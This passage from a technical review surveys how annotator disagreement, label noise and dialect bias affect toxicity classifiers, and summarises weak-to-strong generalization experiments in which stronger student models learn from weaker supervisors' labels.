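Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 annotators to label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson set to see how much disagreement a written rule removes. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect.

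| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference. Annotators who received it seem to have relied on their own opinions, so labels that appear to apply a definition may instead reflect the opinions of a few people.

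Detailed guidelines made the labels more consistent, but consistent labels can still be biased. If the guidelines said to flag every post with a certain slur, annotators could agree perfectly while flagging every friendly use of it, and a student model would learn the rule easily. Critics can at least read guidelines and object to them, which they can't do with an unwritten prejudice.

The wording of the question also affects the labels. A platform that bans obscene comments could ask annotators whether a comment breaks the rule, or ask whether it contains obscene language and infer from that whether it breaks the rule. The two questions are logically equivalent, but *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed that people answer them differently.

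They wrote rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum, each banning three features. For each rule they gathered 2,000 images or texts. Twenty people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and any "yes" counted as a violation. Another 20 read the rule and judged whether the item broke it.

The factual questions produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The difference did not disappear when people who answered the factual questions also learned the purpose, for example that a comment should be "respectful". Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

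Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher. The researchers tested them on new items, using people's judgements of rule violation as the right answers. In all four settings, these models wrongly flagged more items as violations than models trained on such judgements did. Switching to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise.

A larger model made up for only part of the accuracy lost by training on factual labels instead of judgements of rule violation. On the forum comments, replacing a small language model, ALBERT, with the larger BERT raised accuracy by 2.1% when both learned from factual labels. Training ALBERT on judgements of rule violation instead raised it by 5.5%. These figures are uncertain because the two models' ranking varied between training runs, but they fit the idea that a stronger student cannot recover judgements its supervisors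 were never asked to make.

Harsher labels don't necessarily widen the bias gap. In a preliminary analysis of the forum comments, the model trained on factual labels predicted violations more often than the other model did. The increase was 13.5 percentage points for comments that mention men and 14.6 points for comments that mention women, a difference of only 1.1 points.

### Asking the people a remark is about

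*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) argues that the targeted group's labels should be the standard for toxicity, and it introduces a dataset for comparing them with other people's labels. The researchers started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. GPT-4o then wrote hostile and benign conversations around the statements. After removing implausible conversations, the researchers had 4,302 more posts, for a total of 6,822.

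The 828 annotators, all in the United States, used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate how toxic each post would be to the group it was about. Each post received six ratings, three from members of that group (the ingroup) and three from other people (the outgroup), for a total of about 40,000 ratings. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

Ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these cases the outgroup saw harm where the ingroup saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But in posts about Asian people, the outgroup more often missed harm that the ingroup saw.

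Some of this disagreement would exist even if the groups did not differ. If everyone has a 70% chance of calling a certain post toxic, two panels of three people will reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time. But chance would not make most of the disagreements go in the same direction.

The researchers then trained copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on different labels for the same posts and tested them on 669 other posts, treating the ingroup's labels as correct.

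| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of ingroup and outgroup together | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

This test favours the model trained on ingroup labels because it treats ingroup labels as the right answers. If it had used outgroup labels instead, the order could well have been reversed. The result shows only that ingroup labels are better for predicting the ingroup's own opinions, not that the ingroup is right about toxicity. The test is fair if one already accepts that the targeted group should decide what counts as toxic.

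Even on those terms, the advantage is small. The lead of 0.3 points over the combined labels is two posts out of 669, and the lead of 2.9 points over the outgroup labels is about 19. The combined labels may have done well because they use six ratings instead of three, which averages out more random error.

The outgroup result also allows a rough comparison between a student and its supervisors. If the two groups' labels differ as often in the test posts as in the whole dataset, the outgroup's labels would be about 72.5% accurate when scored against the ingroup's. The student trained on the outgroup's labels reached 72.3%, so it was about as accurate as its supervisors, although accuracy alone doesn't show whether its bias gap changed.

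Tests on other datasets avoid the advantage a model has when tested on the kind of labels it was trained on, but they don't compare the ingroup-trained model with the one trained on outgroup labels. Suvarna and colleagues report that on a dataset based on Facebook's written policies, the ingroup-trained model had an F1 score of 76.0, against 74.3 for the original model. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are toxic with the share of toxic posts flagged, and 100 is perfect.)

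It is less clear who should judge a post in AAE. The posts in this dataset are about a group, so they have a possible target. A harmless AAE post may not be about anyone, and the person with the most at stake is its author, who may see it removed. It seems reasonable to extend the argument from targets to authors, but that might not change the labels much, since Sap and colleagues found that Black and white participants rated AAE posts without swearing about equally offensive.

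### Learning each annotator's view

A developer can also postpone the choice of target by training a student to predict each annotator's label separately, then deciding how to combine the predictions. Davani and colleagues did this with 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. They trained a single language model with a separate output for each annotator. A vote among the 18 outputs matched the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels did (F1 of 59.5 against 57.3).

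The two models gave different answers on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these cases, the ordinary model flagged a post that most annotators considered harmless, and most of those posts contained slurs or the names of social groups. Keeping the annotators separate may therefore weaken a student's reliance on identity terms. But the model with separate outputs also flagged fewer posts overall, and it caught 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the ordinary model.

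*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) grouped annotators who tended to agree with each other and trained models to predict each group's label. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this predicted majority labels better than either majority-vote training or modelling annotators one by one. Davani and colleagues also scored against majority labels in the comparison above. Those labels depend partly on how ties are broken. In five of the African languages in the paper's hate speech data, "hate" took priority when four annotators split two against two.

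Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets the developer choose the mix of annotators whose predicted ratings decide the verdict. It predicts how each annotator would rate a comment from 0 to 4, then draws 12 "jurors" to match the chosen mix, such as six women and six men. It does this 100 times and takes the median verdict. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. The standard model was least accurate for Black annotators (off by 1.12, against 0.87 for white annotators), and the new system almost eliminated that difference (0.65 against 0.60).

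When 16 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 13.6% of the classifier's decisions changed. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the original annotators. Whether the changed decisions are corrections depends on whether the moderators chose their jurors well. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier.

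Fleisig and colleagues used ratings from the same source but had the student identify which group a comment targets and predict how that group's members would rate it. When they added annotators' demographics and answers to a survey about online content, the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. They warn against assuming that a group's members all agree, and against using such predictions to replace more diverse annotators.

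Later evidence supports the warning. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict 147,297 ratings that 2,614 annotators gave to texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators whose ratings were in the training data, but giving it an identification number for the annotator improved them much more. Neither helped meaningfully with new annotators.

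The demographic details mostly served to identify individual annotators. They helped when an annotator's combination of details was unique in the data, but gave no consistent benefit when many annotators shared the same combination. The model had learned how particular people rate texts, but little about how, say, older women's ratings differ from younger men's.

This seems to conflict with the results of Fleisig and colleagues, who found that demographics improved their predictions while identification numbers made them slightly worse. The conflict may be partly superficial. In their data, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers nearly always identified one person. Their model may have recognised people more easily from a description in words than from a number.

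If the target is what Black readers think of a post, someone has to ask Black readers, because telling a model that the reader is Black is a poor way to find out.

### What each position counts as amplification or correction

The supervisor here is the majority vote, which flagged 896 of the same 1,000 posts with the reclaimed slur. The student flags all 1,000. The student is the same in every row of the table, but the verdict on it changes.

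| What fixes the target | Right answer for the greeting | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Verdict on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right label, which most annotators recognise | Toxic | 104 posts | None | Removed random errors |
| A policy that bans the slur in all uses | Toxic | 104 posts | None | Removed random errors |
| A policy that allows friendly uses | Harmless | 896 posts | 1,000 posts | Amplification |
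| The judgement of the community concerned | Harmless | 896 posts | 1,000 posts | Amplification |
| The spread of opinion among annotators | 80% say toxic | 9.6 points too high | 20 points too high | Amplification |

In the first two rows, the posts don't affect the bias gap, because the gap counts only harmless posts. In the next two, they widen it by about 10 points if the student treats other harmless posts as its supervisor did. Clearing all 1,000 posts would count as a correction in those two rows and as a serious failure in the first two. Someone who believes in one right label could also side with the community, since most annotators can be wrong about which label is right.

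The last row needs a different measure because a spread of opinion doesn't sort posts into toxic and harmless. It compares the share of posts flagged with the share of annotators who would flag them. 80% of annotators would flag the posts, but majority voting flags 90% of them and the student flags 100%. A student trained on the individual votes could answer "80%" and match the annotators exactly, but still be wrong about the site's users. If half of those users belonged to the community that uses the greeting, and everyone else found it toxic, the right answer would be 50%.

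## Do stronger models see through random label errors?

Some labels will differ at random from whichever target a developer chooses. With enough data, almost any student can average these errors out, but a large neural network can also memorise them. Whether a stronger student does better therefore depends on how much data it has and how long it trains.

### How many labels can be wrong

Suppose a task has K possible labels. The supervisor makes a mistake with probability ρ, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels is then equally likely. Researchers call this symmetric noise. If a certain kind of post has a probability p of being toxic, some of its "toxic" labels come from toxic posts that the supervisor labelled correctly, and the rest come from mistakes on other posts:

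share labelled "toxic" = (1 − ρ)p + (1 − p) × ρ/(K − 1)

which rearranges to

share labelled "toxic" = ρ/(K − 1) + p × (1 − ρK/(K − 1))

The same formula holds for every other label, so the noise multiplies each label's probability by the same factor, 1 − ρK/(K − 1), and then adds the same amount. If the factor is positive, the label that was most probable before the noise is still the most probable after it. The factor reaches zero at an error rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten.

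Random errors still increase the amount of data needed, because they shrink the right label's lead. Symmetric noise multiplies that lead by the relative signal strength defined by Zhu and colleagues. In their theorem, the error due to limited data is proportional to 1/(signal × √n), where n is the number of labels, so reaching the same accuracy takes 1/signal² times as many labels. With two possible labels, a 10% error rate requires about 1.6 times as much data, a 40% rate 25 times as much and a 45% rate 100 times as much. With ten possible labels, a 40% rate requires only about three times as much, because the errors are spread over nine wrong labels.

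Zhu and colleagues also proved that, conversely, the noise must be symmetric at every input for the best answer to remain the best whatever the target labels are, though the noise rate can differ between inputs.

### Training on mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how close real networks come to this limit. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 for each correctly labelled image. A random label is right one time in ten, so at that level 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label were random. A four-layer image network trained on these labels still recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy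 with ten random labels for each correct one.

Larger networks generally lost less accuracy to random labels. With 100 random labels per correct one, the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, recognised only 40% of the digits.

The amount of data the network needed fits the theory well. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 correct labels when α was 10 and 10,000 when α was 50. The signal in this design is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of labels needed should grow in proportion to (1 + α)², and the number of correct labels in proportion to 1 + α. The theory therefore predicts that the network would need 4.6 times as many correct labels at the higher α, and it needed 5 times as many.

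Rolnick and colleagues ran another test, with 20 noisy labels per correct one, in which they made one wrong label more common for each digit. Accuracy hardly changed until that label was almost as common as the right one. In all these tests, though, the errors depended at most on an image's category, not on the image itself.

A year earlier, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that networks can fit labels that contain no information. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce all the training labels but classified new images no better than chance. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. When only some labels were random, the CIFAR-10 networks still fitted all the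 labels, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

These students had enough training data to learn the right answers, at least when few labels were random. They lost accuracy because training continued until they had learned the wrong answers too.

### Regular patterns first, exceptions later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images and followed the networks through training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise exceptions.

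The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to how training adds up corrections from many examples. Suppose an annotator mislabels ten of 100 similar harmless comments as "toxic". Each comment pulls the student's estimate of the probability that such a comment is toxic towards its label, with a force equal to the distance between the estimate and the label. If the estimate starts at 50%, 90 comments pull it down and ten pull it up by 0.5 each, for a net pull of 40 towards "harmless". At an estimate of 10%, the pulls balance (90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9). From then on, the student can fit the labels better only by finding quirks, such as a typo, that distinguish the ten mislabelled comments from the rest.

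Early stopping ends training before the student gets that far. The developer tracks accuracy on held-out examples and stops when it no longer improves. This works even if the held-out labels contain random errors. With two labels and a 20% error rate, a student that is 90% accurate scores 74% on the noisy labels and one that is 80% accurate scores 68%, so the better student still scores higher.

Early in training, a larger network can represent more of the real pattern, and later it can memorise more exceptions. Arpit and colleagues found that networks with more hidden units needed fewer passes through the data to fit all of it. Yet on noisy versions of MNIST, the larger networks also had the best held-out accuracy. They suggest that a large network can store the exceptions without disturbing what it has learned about the other images. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, they found no relationship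 between capacity and held-out accuracy.

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found cases where the largest networks did worse than smaller ones. On MNIST with 60% label noise, medium-width networks had a lower test loss than the widest ones when trained on a twentieth of the images, but not when trained on half. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the error from label noise grows with width and with the ratio of noise to sample size, so extra capacity is riskiest when labels are both noisy and few.

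### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the supervisor confuses each label with each other label, training can take this into account. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, put these rates in a transition matrix T, where Tⱼᵢ is the probability that a post with target label j receives label i. For the class-dependent supervisor described earlier, the matrix is:

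| Target label | Labelled "harmless" | Labelled "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Toxic | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The "forward" correction converts the student's estimates pⱼ of the target labels into a prediction of the supervisor's labels, and scores that prediction instead. When the supervisor's label is i, the loss is

−log Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ pⱼ

This supervisor labelled only 44% of one kind of post "toxic" when 60% were, which misled a student trained without the correction. With the correction, the student's estimate of 60% becomes a predicted label rate of 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 44%, which matches the labels, so the student minimises its loss by answering 60%, the true figure. Patrini and colleagues proved that the correction works for any invertible T, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible student.

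They can also estimate T without any target labels, if each category has at least one example that certainly belongs to it. For example, if a post is certainly toxic and a model of the supervisor's labels gives it a 70% chance of being labelled "toxic", the supervisor must miss 30% of toxic posts.

That last step assumes that errors depend only on the target label, so that the rate for one toxic post applies to all of them. Dialect bias breaks this assumption. Suppose the supervisor above flags 5% of most harmless posts but 40% of harmless AAE posts, which make up a tenth of all harmless posts. The overall rate is 8.5%. Solving for the student's corrected estimate on a harmless AAE post gives

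(0.40 − 0.085) ÷ (0.70 − 0.085) = 51%

Without the correction, the student would have learned 40%, below the 50% threshold, and would not have flagged the post. Correcting with the average error rate raises the estimate above the threshold, so the bias now changes the student's decision. A separate matrix for AAE posts would bring the estimate down to zero, but this requires knowing the supervisor's error rate on those posts.

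### Errors that people make

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared human labeling errors with synthetic ones. They paid crowdworkers to relabel the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with three workers per image, and published the labels as CIFAR-10N. They then measured how often workers mistook each category for each of the others, and generated synthetic labels with errors at the same rates but on random images within each category.

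The table shows accuracy on new images when about 40% of the training labels were wrong.

| Training method | Synthetic errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Divide-Mix | 92.9% | 92.6% |

Standard training on correct labels reached 92.9%, so synthetic errors lowered accuracy by 6 points and human errors by 15. Forward correction recovered little of the loss from human errors. Divide-Mix almost eliminated the difference. It trains two networks, treats hard-to-fit labels as suspect, and uses those images without their labels.

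The 40% set contains more errors than any one annotator's labels, because it uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one. But even with individual workers' labels, about 18% of which were wrong, human errors lowered the accuracy of standard training by 4.5 to 6 points more than synthetic errors did. The difference was only 1.2 points on a similar dataset with 100 categories.

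Wei and colleagues also sorted each category into clusters of similar images and found that workers' error rates differed between clusters by far more than chance would explain. The networks memorised wrong human labels more easily than wrong synthetic ones. People tend to mislabel misleading images, such as trucks that look like cars, and a network can learn that pattern.

Most of these errors were still recoverable, because the most common label for an image was rarely wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the output of a vision model that had learned from images without labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. This reached 95.7% on the 40% set, better than Divide-Mix, with no special treatment of the noise. The stronger pretrained model helped here, probably because it already represented the categories well and the small classifier had little capacity to memorise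 mistakes.

Results on text are less encouraging. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) found that methods for handling noisy labels do not always help BERT, a 2018 language model, and can make it worse. According to a summary of these results in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), BERT needed only early stopping to cope with random errors, but none of the methods improved its best performance when errors depended on the text.

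### Fine-tuned language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three language models of different sizes. The researchers fine-tuned them to classify reviews as positive or negative after flipping some of the training labels.

| Model | Parameters | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
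| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The largest model held up best with 40% of labels flipped, but the middle one did far worse than the smallest. Llama-2 also scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The models also come from different families, and the researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters but trained only small added modules in the other two. The paper cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that training small modules generally makes a model more robust to label noise because it limits memorisation. A clean test would train several sizes of one model family in the same way, with repeated runs.

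The training method can greatly change how much label errors hurt a model. In *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen 3 0.6B to answer financial questions after replacing 20% of the answers with answers to other questions. Their loss function multiplies the effect of each example by P^(−q), where P is the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer. For an answer with a probability of 1%, the multiplier is 100 at q = 1 and about 32 at q = 0.75. The model often gives wrong answers a low probability, so a high q amplifies their effect. The wrong answers lowered the model's score by 6 to 7 points at q = 1 and by less than one point at q = 0.75.

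The amount of data may matter as much as the model. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that an image model trained on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images lost no accuracy when half of the labels were wrong, while models trained on ImageNet subsets of 10 or 100 categories lost accuracy. The runs with wrong labels also used more computation, which could have offset some of the loss.

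Khan and Misri (2026) used much less data in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model on 2,818 short messages, each with a question such as which department should handle it. Random errors in 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, but errors in 20% lowered the model's score by 3.4 points and errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7. When the wrong label was always the option that models most often confused with the right one, a 20% error rate lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate.

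The correct option was still by far the most common label, so neither kind of error should have mattered with unlimited data. But with 12 options and a 20% error rate, random errors leave the right label 78 percentage points ahead of each alternative, while errors that all go to one option leave it only 60 points ahead of that option. Most of these results come from a single training run. Khan and Misri also used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference.

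### When the error is the pattern

Theorists who study weak supervisors tend to treat random errors as the easy case. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) require that the student can imitate its supervisor perfectly, partly to exclude independent label noise, which they call a more trivial source of weak labels.

The mechanisms that protect a student from random errors can make it learn a bias. If annotators flag 70 of 100 similar harmless AAE posts, early training pulls the student's estimated probability of a flag towards 70%. The 30 correct labels are now the exceptions, which a network would memorise late if at all, so early stopping keeps the bias and leaves them out. A method that filters out hard-to-fit labels would discard the correct ones, but it would still appear to work when tested on held-out labels from the same annotators.

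If annotators flag fewer than half of each kind of harmless AAE post, the student can still learn to see through the errors, but it needs more data for AAE than for other posts. Suppose again that annotators flag 40% of harmless AAE posts and 5% of other harmless posts, but that the errors are random within each group. The signal is 0.2 for AAE and 0.9 for the rest, so by the 1/signal² rule the student needs about 20 times as many examples of each kind of AAE post to learn the right answer equally well. If a tenth of the harmless posts are in AAE, the student will usually have fewer examples of each kind in AAE than in other posts. The average error rate on harmless posts is then 8.5%, below the level at which Khan and Misri could detect any harm from random errors. A developer who tested the student with random flips at that rate would conclude that the labels were good enough.

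## What do strong models do when a weaker supervisor's errors follow a pattern?

Researchers studying flawed supervisors often use a small model instead of people. They can test it on questions with known answers, and its errors are systematic because it tends to misjudge the same kinds of example. Burns and colleagues had small models supervise larger ones from the GPT-4 family. The larger models nearly always became more accurate than their supervisors, but they also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes, especially those that were easy to predict.

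### Language questions, chess and preferences

The experiments had models answer 22 sets of two-choice language questions (such as whether an excuse is valid), look for the best next move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred. Developers use such preferences to train a reward model, whose scores for responses guide another model's training. The table gives the PGR, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closed.

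| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Pairs of ChatGPT responses | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

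Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language questions and the preferences as an open question. Toxicity labels are yes-or-no judgements about a text, like the language questions, but depend on people's opinions, like the preferences, so it is hard to guess which figure would apply to them.

The fixes that helped also differed by task. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last and supervising the next, helped in chess but did little for language questions and nothing for preferences. For preferences, training the student first on the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

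PGR can fall even when larger students are more accurate. In a separate test, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised two stronger vision models. The weaker student reached 60.7%, and its ceiling was 63.7%. The stronger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was lower (42% against 58%). In chess, however, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

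### How many mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time. Even if the student shares all of the supervisor's right answers, the other 10 points of agreement must be on wrong answers, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

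Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This is good evidence that stronger students can override systematic errors, because all the students learned from the same labels and the larger ones had more capacity to reproduce them.

But the supervisors made these errors because they lacked an ability that the student had. A large model that reads double negatives correctly can copy a small model's misreadings only by learning when small models get confused, and pretraining gives it little reason to know that. Prejudice may be easier to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and so might simply imitate their human supervisors. A language model that has read many hostile reactions to African American English may already be able to predict which harmless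 posts a prejudiced annotator would flag.

More labels help a student average out its supervisor's random errors, but they also help it learn the systematic ones. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits its supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

In the preference experiments, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the target labels often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the training examples once. The student was learning the kinds of errors the supervisor tended to make. It could not have been memorising individual wrong labels, as networks do with random noise, because it had not yet seen any example twice. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

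This is consistent with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, because a student can lose part of its lead during training and still finish with fewer of the supervisor's errors than a smaller student.

Stopping training early helps less against patterned errors than against random ones. On the language questions, stopping when the student best matched held-out target labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. Stopping when it best matched held-out labels from the supervisor raised PGR by only about 5 points. A student that has begun to copy its supervisor's errors still appears to be improving when it is scored against that supervisor's labels.

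### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective so that a student could disagree with its supervisor. Their auxiliary confidence loss is

(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, s)

where f is the student's estimated probability of "yes", w is the supervisor's, and s is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far an estimate is from a label. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a blend of the two answers, (1 − α)w + αs. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

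Suppose the supervisor gives a harmless AAE post an 80% chance of being toxic. A student trained only on the supervisor's labels learns to predict 80%. If the student currently leans towards "harmless" and α is 0.75, the new training target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 20%, so the student keeps its own answer. But if it leans towards "toxic", the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1 = 95%, which is higher than the supervisor's own estimate. The method could therefore make the student amplify the supervisor's bias rather than just inherit it, if the student already shares that bias or learns it early in training, while α is still small.

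The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It worked mainly by making the student copy fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the target labels better than it matched the labels it had learned from. The student also lost less accuracy late in training. Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

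Standard defences against noisy labels did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers tried a loss function designed for label noise, stronger penalties on large parameters, training only small added modules, and even adding random errors to the supervisor's labels.

It is unclear how well the confidence loss would work for toxicity. In the language tasks, about half of the answers were "yes", so the method rounded the student's estimates so that half of each batch became "yes". For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues say the share of "yes" answers should come from the supervisor's predictions. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the prejudiced supervisor flags 2,000 toxic posts and 1,000 harmless ones in a dialect, or 30% of the total. The method would then treat as toxic the 30% of posts that the student scores as most toxic, although only 20% are toxic. Even a student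 that ranked every toxic post above every harmless one would learn to flag 1,000 harmless posts.

### Equally accurate supervisors with different errors

To test whether the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes they could control. They took a mid-sized model's internal representations of some science questions, each a long list of numbers, and trained linear classifiers on them. Each supervisor could use only the first part of each list, while the students could use the whole list and could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly.

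The students mostly copied their supervisors' errors. They were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, some of which they flipped at random to match the supervisors' error rates. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

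A third version combined the two kinds of error. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of noisy labels predicts.

They also tested fine-tuned language models with six sets of labels. All six had the same error rate, but the wrong labels fell on different examples:

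| Source or location of the errors | What it represents |
|---|---|
| A weak model's own predictions | Errors from lack of ability |
| Random examples | Random label noise |
| The longest examples | A systematic error that is easy to learn |
| The shortest examples | Another error tied to length |
| Examples a strong model was least sure about | Errors on difficult cases |
| Examples a strong model confidently got right | Errors that contradict what the student could know |

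The students' accuracy varied widely between sets of labels. When the labels contained a weak model's errors, students often improved for a while and then began to copy them. They learned errors on the longest examples much faster. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. The confidence loss reduced copying of the weak model's errors, and it sometimes helped even when errors were easy to imitate.

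Bias against a dialect probably resembles the errors on long examples more than a weak model's confusion. Dialect is easy to recognise, since a model that only counts words can detect it. The rule is arguably simpler too, because a student only has to recognise AAE to copy a supervisor that flags everything in AAE, whereas copying the errors on long examples requires working out the right answer and then reversing it.

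In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the question itself. They ended every prompt with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", using "correct" or "incorrect" to match the supervisor's label, so the student could imitate its supervisor just by reading the prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so the average benefit could have been zero, although several tasks still improved. Making the labels easy to imitate removed nearly all of the student's advantage, even though the labels were as accurate as before.

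A student model can copy its supervisor's mistakes and still retain the information needed to avoid them. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used target labels to train a linear classifier on the models' internal representations. This classifier was 78% accurate, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on models without the fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on target labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, although extracting them still required target labels.

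### Do the two models make the same mistakes?

A student can override its supervisor only where it would have answered differently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this difference predicts how much the student gains. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

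(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they instead agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, using the confidence loss. Students gained most on tasks where they had been least similar to their supervisors before this training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflected the accuracy gap between the two models. After controlling for that gap, the researchers found a correlation of −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of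 the remaining variation. Similarity is therefore a modest predictor of the gains, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown it to be a cause.

The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and 82.5% after training on their supervisors' labels. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, and students trained on target labels averaged 86.3%. These averages correspond to a PGR of 46%.

The most useful figures on bias come from test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on target labels got right. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%, even with a training method designed to prevent copying. The students also learned from their supervisors. Where the supervisor was right and the student trained on target labels was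 wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time.

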